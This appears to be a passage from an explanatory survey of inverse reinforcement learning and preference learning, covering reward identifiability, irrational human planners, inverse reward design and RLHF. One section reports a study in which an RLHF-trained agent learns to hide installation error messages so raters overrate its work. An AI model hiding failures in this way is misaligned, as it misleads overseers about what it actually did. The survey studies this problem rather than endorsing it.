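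The remaining ambiguity matters only if the rewards that fit the evidence give different answers to the question we want the reward to answer. Every kind of evidence in the table is enough to find the best policy in the environment where the data came from, except error-free comparisons, which can fall short when outcomes depend on chance. The robot can know that Nora ranks coffee above tea and tea above water without knowing whether she would swap a guaranteed tea for a coin toss between coffee and water.

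### People who change their minds as rewards get closer

All these results assume exponential discounting, in which each step of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. Psychologists find that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. It weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + kt), where k is a positive number, so each further step of delay reduces the reward's value by a smaller proportion.

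Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate this with a gym membership. Buying it is worth −1, exercising is worth −16 and enjoying the benefits afterwards is worth 30. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so a person buys the membership. Once they have it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home instead.

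"Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting" proves that when someone discounts future rewards in any non-exponential way, their behaviour doesn't contain enough information for IRL to identify the correct optimal policy. If they discount exponentially and their choices are Boltzmann-rational, their behaviour does contain enough, at least if the environment stays the same.

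A simplified version of the gym example suggests why. Suppose the robot only sees her once she has the membership. Values of −16 for exercise and 30 for the benefits predict the same behaviour as values of −3 and 4, because both pairs make exercising worth −1 at that point. One step earlier, the first pair makes exercising worth −8 + 10 = 2, and the second makes it worth −1.5 + 1.33 ≈ −0.17. Her earlier self would therefore want her to exercise under the first pair but not the second. Exponential discounting can't produce this difference, because moving one step back multiplies the values of exercise and the benefits by the same number.

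### Getting better evidence

The most direct remedy is to watch the person in several environments. If Nora keeps taking the river path after the council reroutes it, the robot can discard the reshaped reward.

Amin and Singh calculated how quickly this could work for an experimenter who can rewire the world at will and see a perfect planner's whole policy each time:

1. Pair up the states and let the person choose which of each pair to stay in. Keep the winners and repeat until one state, the best, is left.
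2. Find the worst state in the same way.
3. For every other state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjust the odds until she is nearly indifferent, which shows where the state lies between the two.

A single experiment can test many states at once. With 1,000 states, 10 experiments find the best state, 10 find the worst and 7 estimate the rewards of all the others to within 1% of the range. Nobody can redesign Nora's life like this, so Amin and Singh also studied an experimenter who must choose from a fixed set of environments. Always choosing the environment guaranteed to eliminate the most candidate rewards takes only slightly more experiments than the best possible strategy. In their simulated mazes, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best method restricted to a single maze misjudged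 the value of at least one square by more than 5.

The two-environment result in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* requires environments that are different enough. For Boltzmann choosers, we can say more precisely what that means. Suppose the reward depends on the state and action. A wrong reward survives both sets of observations only if its difference from the true one is a potential shaping in each environment:

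γE₁[Φ₁(s′)] − Φ₁(s) = γE₂[Φ₂(s′)] − Φ₂(s) for every state s and action a,

where E₁ and E₂ average over the next state in each environment. If only constant Φ₁ and Φ₂ satisfy these equations, the observations determine the reward up to a constant. If the environments are identical, any Φ₁ = Φ₂ will do, and the second environment adds nothing.

A single environment is sometimes enough to identify the reward, depending on how its states connect (Kim and colleagues, *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). Suppose Nora's reward depends only on which of four rooms she is in, and the rooms are numbered in order around a ring. If she has to move to a neighbouring room every minute, she will spend every other minute in an odd-numbered room whatever she does. Her choices can show how much she prefers room 1 to room 3, but not whether she prefers odd rooms to even ones. If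 she can also stay put, her choices determine the whole reward up to a constant.

Instead of watching one person in several environments, we can watch several people. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines this approach. Two people with different discount factors (γ in the equations above) can provide different constraints on the reward even in the same environment. But they must share a reward function, which is plausible for two taxi drivers on the same pay scheme and less so for Nora and her neighbour.

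The robot can also ask the person questions. Amin and Singh mention earlier methods that ask what she would do in a chosen state, or whether some reward exceeds a given amount. The first kind of question saves time but can't remove the ambiguity caused by potential shaping, because even her complete policy would fit both the original and the shaped rewards. Asking how much the river is worth to her could remove it, if she knows the answer.

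### Choosing without knowing the reward

When no more evidence is available, the robot can choose robustly by picking the option with the smallest worst-case loss. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) also calculates that loss, so the designer can see whether the evidence is good enough to act on.

In one example, a simulated person, Alice, likes some objects on a road more than others, and the task is to estimate how much more reward she would get from always steering right than from always steering left. The true answer is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, including demonstrations and comparisons, the rewards that fit the feedback give answers from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can't be wrong by more than 0.82, whereas picking one of the fitting rewards arbitrarily could give an error of up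 to 1.64. But the range includes both positive and negative numbers, so it is still unclear which way Alice would rather steer.

Robust choices can also be wrong. Suppose that after the council reroutes Nora's paths, the robot considers only the true reward and the reshaped one. Choosing Right loses 1 if the first is correct, and choosing Left loses 5 if the second is. The robust choice is therefore Right, which is worse for Nora. Bayesian IRL could avoid this by giving the reshaped reward a low prior probability, but her old walks give the robot no reason to do so.

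### Predicting an agent whose reward is known

Even knowing an agent's reward isn't always enough to predict what it will do in a new environment, because its choices also depend on its beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study an AI system whose decisions and rewards an observer can see. They assume that the system maximises expected reward and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in its original environment. The observer doesn't know the system's world model, meaning its beliefs about what causes what.

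One example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure also affects the outcome. In the 40% of patients with healthy blood pressure, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. What will the AI choose for patients who take a second drug that gives everyone healthy blood pressure?

The observer knows how the treatments work for the 40% whose blood pressure was already healthy. For the other 60%, the AI could believe anything about what would happen once the drug changed their blood pressure. It might therefore expect treatment 1 to succeed in anywhere from 40% to 100% of cases, and treatment 0 in 20% to 80%. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

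Bellot and colleagues prove that this test is exact. An observer can rule out a decision only if its highest possible value is lower than another decision's lowest possible value. Otherwise, some world model that fits all the observations would make the AI choose that decision. Predictions improve when the new situation was already common in the old environment. If 80% of patients already had healthy blood pressure, and the treatments worked equally well for them, treatment 1 would succeed in at least 80% of cases and treatment 0 in at most 60%. The observer could then be sure that the AI wouldn't choose treatment 0.

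## What can be inferred when people do not act rationally?

Nora drinks coffee at ten every evening and then lies awake until two. She may think the coffee is worth the lost sleep, she may never have connected the two, or she may resolve every morning to stop and then give in every night. A helpful robot should make the coffee in the first case, point out the connection in the second and maybe offer decaf in the third, but it observes the same behavior in all three.

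The methods described so far avoid this problem by assuming a model of how people choose, usually that they choose perfectly or make Boltzmann-style mistakes. In a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered what happens without such an assumption. He imagined having unlimited computing power and a complete record of what a person would do in any situation. He argued that inferring what she wants would still be hard, because a perfect prediction of her behaviour includes her mistakes. To do better than she does, a machine has to identify which of her actions are mistakes, and it can't work that out from more data of the same kind.

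### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalized this worry as a theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which is everything that leads from what she wants to what she does, including her biases. Applying the planner to the reward gives her policy, p(R) = π. The robot knows π exactly and has to work out p and R.

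Their first result is that any reward function fits any policy. They prove this by pairing an arbitrary reward with a planner that does what Nora does, whatever the reward. Watching her in new environments can reduce the ambiguities in the previous section, but not this one, because the planner can reproduce her behaviour in any number of environments.

The robot therefore can't limit how badly it might serve Nora. Regret is the reward lost by following one policy when another would have been best. Suppose that under some reward function R, the robot's policy is worth V, the best policy V_max and the worst V_min. If R is Nora's true reward, the regret is V_max − V. But −R fits her behaviour equally well, and if that is her true reward, the worst policy becomes the best one and the regret is V − V_min. The two regrets add up to V_max − V_min, so at least one is half of that or more. Applying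 this to the R with the largest V_max − V_min shows that every policy risks at least half of the worst possible regret. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about agents that receive a corrupted reward signal.

Suppose coffee is worth 1 to Nora and another drink −1, or the reverse, and the robot can't tell which. If it always makes coffee, it may do 2 worse than if it had made the drink she likes. If it tosses a coin, it does 1 worse on average, whichever drink she likes.

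Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that without assumptions about rationality, attempts to maximise a person's reward are "essentially futile". This conclusion is stronger than the bound supports, because the bound only shows that the robot's policy would be bad under some reward function. A robot could still do well if it had reason to think that reward function unlikely.

### Why simple explanations don't help

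Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. They describe three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any explanation can be.

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about Nora |
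|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: does what Nora does, whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | She wants nothing at all |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants everything she does, exactly as she does it |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and always picks it anyway |

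A robot that accepted the first explanation would have no reason to choose one action over another. If it accepted the second, it would never correct a mistake. If it accepted the third, it would try to stop her from doing anything she does now.

The three explanations in the table are almost as simple as any explanation that fits Nora's behaviour can be. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces her behaviour is a million bits long. Running a fitting explanation's planner on its reward also reproduces her behaviour, so no such explanation can be much shorter than a million bits. Each of the three consists of Nora's million-bit program and a few extra lines of code.

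Suppose the correct explanation is that Nora values sleep and plans badly. We can also explain her behaviour by putting a minus sign in front of her reward and another inside her planner, which describes a woman who hates sleep and is just as bad at avoiding it. This explanation predicts the same behaviour and is almost exactly as simple, so even a robot that had somehow ruled out the three absurd explanations couldn't use simplicity to tell whether Nora values sleep or hates it.

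Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but don't prove, that the correct explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones. One of their arguments is that a full account of someone's planner has to include the size of each bias. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The account also has to settle what counts as a mistake, and people disagree about that. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about risk, people gave different answers, and some changed theirs after hearing an argument.

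If the conjecture is right, a preference for simplicity favours the wrong answer. The standard version halves an explanation's prior probability for each extra bit, so an explanation 100 bits longer starts out about 10³⁰ times less likely. Even if the conjecture is wrong, the correct explanation might be about as simple as the absurd ones, so simplicity still wouldn't single it out.

### Does the argument depend on the programming language?

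The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Someone could design a language in which the correct account of Nora is the single symbol 0 and every other account takes millions of symbols. Translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, but that number depends on the pair of languages and has no upper limit.

Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to "reasonable" languages. They call a language reasonable if turning any explanation into one of the three absurd ones, or into its negated twin, adds at most c bits, where c is a number we consider low enough. The result follows almost immediately from this definition, and the substantive claim is that ordinary languages meet it.

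That claim is plausible because finding the action with the highest reward takes only a short loop, and negating a function takes only a minus sign. A language with a good description of human values built in could make the correct explanation shorter, but its designer would already have solved the problem. But c has no agreed value, and the theorem can't be used to rank two explanations whose lengths differ by less than c.

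Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting running time as well as length doesn't exclude the greedy explanation if the planner can read the reward function's source code. The planner can then take a shortcut instead of working out what Nora would do once for every action it considers. They also consider requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. That rules out all three absurd explanations, but it still allows an explanation that uses one of them in half of all situations and another in the rest.

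*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* concludes that a robot needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that nobody can derive from behaviour alone. Boltzmann rationality is one, because it specifies which actions to count as mistakes. "People rarely want to lie awake until two" would be another.

### What a slightly wrong human model costs

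In practice, researchers choose a model of human behavior and hope it is close enough. Any gap between the model and how people actually behave is called misspecification, and standard models always have some. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study by Manu Orsini and colleagues that found detectable differences between human data and data simulated with the usual assumptions.

The Boltzmann formula treats each mistake as independent of the others, so inferences based on it can go wrong when people act out of habit. Suppose Nora has come to prefer tea but still presses the coffee button every morning without thinking. With the numbers from the first section, each press is about six times as likely from someone who prefers coffee, so ten presses give odds of exp(18), or about 66 million to one, that she prefers coffee.

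Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in a robot's assumptions about how people choose are harmless when it has unlimited data. If the robot assumes that people choose perfectly, no such error is harmless. If it assumes Boltzmann rationality, it will still find the best policy for anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best action most often, whatever the exact pattern of their mistakes. But if Nora's late coffee is a mistake, she doesn't meet this condition, because the coffee is her most frequent choice.

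When the robot needs to rank all policies correctly, including the mediocre ones, it can be wrong only about Nora's reliability, β. If her β is 2 and the robot assumes 1, it infers values twice as large as the true ones, and the ranking stays the same.

Neither model is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. In 2024, Skalse and Abate showed that even a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee nearly correct policies, as they had presumed it would in the 2022 paper.

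Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. Reward functions at distance 0 rank all policies the same way, and those at distance 1 rank them in opposite orders. Two unrelated reward functions are usually about 0.5 apart. They prove that if the robot's discount factor is even slightly wrong, the reward it learns can be as far from the true one as an unrelated reward. This holds in any environment where actions make a difference somewhere.

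Their explanation uses three states, which we can turn into another of Nora's walks. She can go straight home, which is worth 0, or through the park, where entering is worth 1 and leaving is worth 0. Her real discount factor is 0.9, but the robot assumes 0.91. It might then infer that entering the park is worth −181 and leaving it is worth 200:

- With the robot's discount factor, the park is worth −181 + 0.91 × 200 = 1, which fits her behaviour perfectly.
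- With her real one, it is worth −181 + 0.9 × 200 = −1.

If an engineer later corrects the discount factor but keeps the learned reward, the robot will send her straight home. This is potential shaping again, except that the added and subtracted potentials no longer cancel. A smaller error in the discount factor needs larger rewards to have the same effect. If the robot had assumed 0.901, the rewards would be −1,801 and 2,000.

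These rewards are unrealistic for a walk in the park. A robot that considered only rewards between −10 and 10 would misjudge the park by at most 0.1. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that they analyze the worst case and that limiting the candidate rewards might avoid the problem, as long as the true reward is still among them. The theorem rules out a guarantee for robots that consider every possible reward, but it doesn't establish how large the error would usually be.

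They prove the same thing for small errors in the transition probabilities. Small errors in the observed behaviour can be worse, and can lead a robot to rank policies almost exactly backwards. The simplest case is someone who is nearly indifferent. If Nora presses coffee 50.1% of the time, a slight miscount reverses her apparent preference, though she would lose very little from the mistake. Ignoring very small reward functions doesn't fix this, because potential shaping can make a reward function large without making her care more about the choice.

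### Building biases into the model

One response is to model people's biases and have the robot infer them together with the reward. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. Someone who walks across town to a café that closed last week probably wanted lunch, but a robot can infer this only if its model of her allows that she may not know the café has closed.

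For hyperbolic discounting, they distinguish naive people, who don't foresee that they will change their minds, from sophisticated people, who do. Their example involves a doughnut shop. Suppose Nora values a doughnut at 5 and dinner at a vegetarian café at 10, and divides the value of anything t steps away by 1 + t. The short route passes the doughnut shop after three steps and reaches the café after five. A detour that avoids the shop reaches the café after six.

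| | Doughnut | Café by the short route | Café by the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | 5/4 = 1.25 | 10/6 ≈ 1.67 | 10/7 ≈ 1.43 |
| Value at the shop door | 5 | 10/3 ≈ 3.33 | – |

A naive Nora takes the short route, expecting to reach the café, but gives in and buys a doughnut on the way. A sophisticated Nora knows that she would give in on the short route, so she takes the detour. A robot that assumed consistent planning would conclude that the first Nora prefers doughnuts and that the second somewhat likes the longer street. With the right model of how each Nora plans, it could find that they want the same things.

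This doesn't contradict the impossibility result. The researchers chose which biases to include, and that choice is a normative assumption.

Biases can even make behaviour more informative. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which a rational person moves away from a hole whatever the nearby rewards are worth, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards from her choice. An optimist risks falling in and heads for the larger reward. Suppose the rewards are worth 1 and 4, falling in is worth −10, and the real chance of falling is one half. Going for the larger reward is then worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 10 = −3, so a rational person stays away. An optimist who puts the chance of falling at 10% expects 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6 from the larger reward and −0.1 from the smaller one, so she goes for the larger one and an observer can tell which it is.

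The robot benefits only if it knows that she is an optimist. If it thought she was rational, it would have to conclude that the reward was worth more than 10 to her, because nothing less would justify the risk. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that Chan and colleagues tested many models of bias from psychology and found that wrong models can cause large errors in the inferred reward. They also found that making the model more accurate reduces those errors, which is more encouraging than the worst-case theorems.

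Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so another approach is to learn the planner from data. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) learned the planner and the reward in separate steps. Armstrong and Mindermann, discussing an earlier version of this work, describe two assumptions that make it possible. One is that people are close to noisily rational, so a planner with many adjustable parameters starts out noisily rational and then adapts to fit a systematically biased agent. The other is that the planner can learn from examples labelled with the right answers. Armstrong and Mindermann called the work a promising first try, but Shah and colleagues concluded that the approach faces serious practical difficulties.

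A more recent model lets people's foresight vary from moment to moment. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used data from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Its version of adversarial IRL learns one reward function and several policies, each adding up that reward over a different number of steps, from 2 to 10 for pedestrians and from 12 to 24 (2.4 to 4.8 seconds) for drivers. A separate component estimates how far ahead people are looking in each situation. The Google Maps model, by comparison, used the same horizon for everybody.

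Kim and colleagues tested the model on road layouts and traffic scenarios that they had kept out of training. It correctly predicted 64.7% of pedestrians' actions, compared with 54.9% for standard adversarial IRL, and 71.8% of drivers' actions, compared with 62.9%.

This is good evidence about how people plan, but much weaker evidence about what they want. Better prediction can't show that the model separates planner from reward correctly, since the absurd explanations in the earlier table predict perfectly. Kim and colleagues also report that their reward function is consistent with the one standard adversarial IRL learned, so the improvement in prediction came mainly from the planner. The inferred planning depth does correlate with people's own reports of anxiety and impulsivity, which provides some evidence from outside the task.

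### How people understand each other

An obvious objection to the impossibility result is that people routinely infer what others want, even when those others don't act rationally. If Nora lies awake swearing at two in the morning, her neighbour doesn't conclude that she wants to be awake. People often agree about what someone was trying to do and whether she made a mistake.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to people too. If people reach similar conclusions from the same behaviour, they must share normative assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. This makes the problem look more tractable, because researchers could try to find those assumptions and give them to machines. It is less clear how far people share them. The psychologist Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so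 researchers may also have to choose whose assumptions a machine should use.

Another possibility is to look inside the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, though he has been betting as if he had them. Alice calls. She may want to win money and believe, based on the odds, that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and believe, based on his confidence, that he probably does. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

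If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code and see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. That works only if we know what the variables in the code stand for, and for a human brain we would first have to work out what is equivalent to a variable. We could also watch Alice play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards. Most people would find that convincing, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that they would be relying on many normative assumptions to interpret what she did.

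## What do comparisons, corrections and instructions reveal about preferences?

So far, the robot has mostly watched Nora go about her day. She can also choose between two plans it shows her, push its arm aside, tell it to keep off the rug or write a reward function for it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that a robot can interpret all of these in the same way, as choices from a set of options. It needs three things:

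1. **The options:** everything she could have done instead.
2. **A grounding function ψ:** a rule that translates each option into robot behaviour. A reward function scores what the robot does, so it can't score a sentence or a push directly.
3. **A human model:** Jeon and colleagues use Boltzmann rationality, so the probability that she picks option c is proportional to exp(β × r(ψ(c))), where r is her reward function.

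The robot then updates its belief with Bayes' rule, as it did with her button presses.

| What Nora does | What else she could have done | The robot behaviour it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two plans | Pick the other | The plan she picked |
| Pushes the arm | Push it differently, or not at all | The original path, bent smoothly through the new point |
| Gives an instruction | Give another instruction | Any behaviour that obeys it, all equally likely |
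| Switches the robot off | Leave it running | Staying where it is from then on |
| Writes a reward function | Write a different one | What the robot would do with it in training |

Suppose a robot is carrying coffee over Nora's laptop and she pushes its arm to one side. The detour has a utility of −1 for her because it takes longer. The original path has a utility of −3 if she minds having coffee above the laptop and 0 if she doesn't. Assume she can only give this push or do nothing. With β = 2, she pushes with probability 98% if she minds and 12% if she doesn't. If the robot started at 50%, it now assigns an 89% probability that she minds, and tomorrow it can take the detour without a push.

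The robot may be wrong about which options Nora had, though, because nobody lists them. If she pushed the arm 10 centimetres because she couldn't reach any further, a robot that thinks she could have pushed it 50 will underestimate how much she minds.

Knowing what else a person could have said also helps the robot understand instructions. Jeon and colleagues mention "Do not go into the water", which a robot could obey by never moving. Suppose Nora says "keep off the rug". She wants the robot either to bring her coffee round the rug or to stand still. The action she wants is worth 2 to her, and the other is worth 0. Both actions obey the instruction, so on average it is worth 1 whichever she wants, and its literal meaning doesn't help the robot decide. But she could have said "stay there", which is worth 0 if she wants coffee and 2 if she wants the robot to stand still. With β = 2, she would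 say "keep off the rug" 88% of the time if she wants coffee and 12% of the time if she wants the robot to stand still, so the robot should probably bring the coffee.

The robot combines several kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, assuming that they are independent once the reward is fixed. It can also work out which kind to ask for next. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative when the robot knew little, and comparisons became more useful later, for fine-tuning.

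### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to the reward function itself. In its example, an engineer named Alice programs a robot, Rob, to reach a target across dirt and grass. Her reward function favours short routes and penalises grass, but it doesn't penalise lava because she hasn't thought about it. If Rob later encounters lava and optimises her reward function literally, it will drive through the lava whenever that route is shorter.

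Inverse reward design treats what Alice wrote as evidence of what she wants. It assumes that she tends to write reward functions that produce good behaviour in the environment she has in mind. Let w be the weights she really places on time, grass, lava and so on, and let w̃ be the weights she writes down. Then

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × w · φ̃),

where φ̃ lists how much of each feature Rob would accumulate in the training environment if he followed w̃. The training environment has no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero whatever Alice writes. Her true weight on lava therefore has no effect on this probability, and Rob's belief about lava stays where it started. He learns about grass from her reward function and nothing about lava.

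Rob still has to act on that belief. Suppose he thinks that a square of lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10 to Alice, and that crossing it saves 4. If he averages the three values, he gets 0, so he crosses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have him plan for the worst case instead, so he goes round.

A robot that plans this way also avoids good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that Rob would steer clear of a giant pot of gold, and they expect that asking the designer more questions will be the key to fixing this. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) develops this idea with a system that proposes new environments to the designer and learns from the reward functions she writes for them. If it showed Alice a map with lava, it would learn from her reward function whether Rob should avoid the lava.

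In simulated grid worlds where Rob had a detector for each kind of terrain, he reliably avoided the lava when he used inverse reward design. In a harder version, he had 50 raw sensor readings per square and no lava detector. He still avoided lava if Alice had based her reward on the raw readings, but did worse if she had based it on a classifier, which could mistake lava for the target. The designers were simulated too, so these experiments don't test whether real engineers make the mistakes the model assumes.

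### From comparisons to a reward model

When Nora compares two options, A and B, the Boltzmann formula has only two terms in its denominator. Dividing through by exp(r_A) gives

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Here β is absorbed into the units of reward. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. She prefers A to B 73% of the time if A is worth 1 more, and 88% of the time if A is worth 2 more.

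Developers of language models use this formula to learn from people's comparisons of two answers to the same prompt. They fit a reward model, a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. The loss for each comparison is −log of the probability the model assigns to the rater's choice. If the model scores the chosen answer 0.5 and the rejected one 1.5, that probability is only 27% and the loss is 1.31, so training raises the first score and lowers the second. If raters choose A over B 73% of the time, A's score settles about 1 above B's.

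Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to maximise

average reward − λ × KL(new model, starting model).

The KL term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from where they started, and λ sets the penalty for moving. The best solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/λ) and rescales. With λ = 0.5, a reward advantage of 1 over the only alternative multiplies an answer's odds by about 7.4. This raises a starting probability of 50% to 88%, but raises 1% to only 7%.

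Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same relationship in reverse. It treats the change in an answer's probability as a measure of its reward and puts this measure into the Bradley–Terry formula. This lets it train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard training of chat assistants as two stages. The model first learns to imitate good answers through supervised fine-tuning, then undergoes preference optimisation with RLHF or a variant such as DPO.

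RLHF is a form of preference learning because, like IRL, it infers a reward from people's choices through a human model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) reviews language-model alignment from this angle. But RLHF produces one score for each answer, whereas the robot in Nora's kitchen kept a belief about what she wanted and could ask her. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) argues that training for highly rated single answers discourages a model from asking clarifying questions. If Nora asks for a coffee recipe without mentioning her equipment, a rater may prefer a confident espresso recipe to a question, even if the question would have led to better coffee. The paper proposes replacing RLHF with assistance games, partly because they keep the assistant's uncertainty about what the user wants and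 let the two communicate.

### When raters can't see everything

RLHF learns from what raters think happened. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what goes wrong when raters see only part of what happened. In their main example, an AI agent is asked to install software and the rater reads the log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages. If the log is empty, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure.

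Suppose the installation works half the time. Success is worth 4 to the user, a visible failure −3, a hidden failure −5 and skipping the installation 0. A trusting rater who sees an empty log thinks the chance of a hidden failure is only 10%.

| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | −0.5 | 1.75 |
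| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.5 |

RLHF would train this agent to hide errors. With these numbers, showing errors looks better only if the rater suspects a hidden failure at least 60% of the time.

An agent can score better by making raters overestimate its performance more, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. Sceptical raters can cause the opposite problem, overjustification, in which the agent sacrifices real value to prove that it did well. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends an hour with her adviser going through last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

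"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that if RLHF, given unlimited comparisons, prefers a policy that is worse than the true best one, raters must overestimate that policy more, or underestimate it less, than they do the best one. This follows because a policy's apparent value is its true value, plus the average amount by which raters overestimate it, minus the average amount by which they underestimate it. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what raters see.

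Their own experiments are small simulations, but they cite two 2024 studies, by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, as detailed evidence of such deception in practice.

One remedy is to model what raters believe when they see a log. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. It found the best policy in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. In that case and the failed one, the log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was hiding errors, so comparisons can't reveal how differently people value hiding errors and not hiding them. The method also requires knowing raters' beliefs, at least approximately. Lang and colleagues mention two alternatives, which are combining easy partial checks with some laborious full ones, and letting raters question the model about what it did. The second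 requires a way to get truthful answers, which they describe as an unsolved problem.

### When raters want different things

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Its developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for their studies. Suppose the information is worth 10 to the 20% of users with low incomes and −1 to everyone else. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the chatbot should include it. But 80% of users prefer an answer without it, so the reward model scores answers that include it 1.39 lower, and the chatbot learns to leave it out.

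The reward model gets no information about who made each comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if raters compare random pairs, a flexible enough reward model ranks answers by how often they beat another answer chosen at random, which is a voting rule called the Borda count. This happens because training adjusts each answer's score until its predicted number of wins matches its actual number.

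The highest-scoring answer may be nobody's favourite. If half of raters rank four answers A, C, D, B and the other half rank them B, C, D, A, then C beats another answer chosen at random two thirds of the time, while A and B each win half the time, so C gets the highest score. C may be a good compromise, or it may be nearly useless to everyone and only slightly better than D. The comparisons are the same in both cases, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from such data. The result also depends on which answers the developers included, since the other three would tie without D.

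Pooling causes less trouble when raters' differences act like random noise that affects every answer in the same way. Under mild conditions, the reward model then ranks answers by their average value.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest giving each answer a range of possible scores, which is wide when raters disagree. A cautious developer can then judge answers by the bottom of the range. The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which half of the comparisons are about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. They then checked how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which people design to trick chatbots.

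| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, both, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, both, using the bottom 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Using the average of the range did worse than an ordinary reward model, so the improvement comes from caution. These figures describe the reward models' scores, and Siththaranjan and colleagues infer from them how a chatbot trained on those scores would behave.

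Developers can avoid some of the pooling of preferences if they know which group a user belongs to. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) describes learning separate reward functions for adults and children and using both to train one language model, which adapts its answers to the audience. The adult reward function still averages over disagreements among adults, and fairness between users with conflicting aims is a separate problem.

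### Comparisons that are mostly about style

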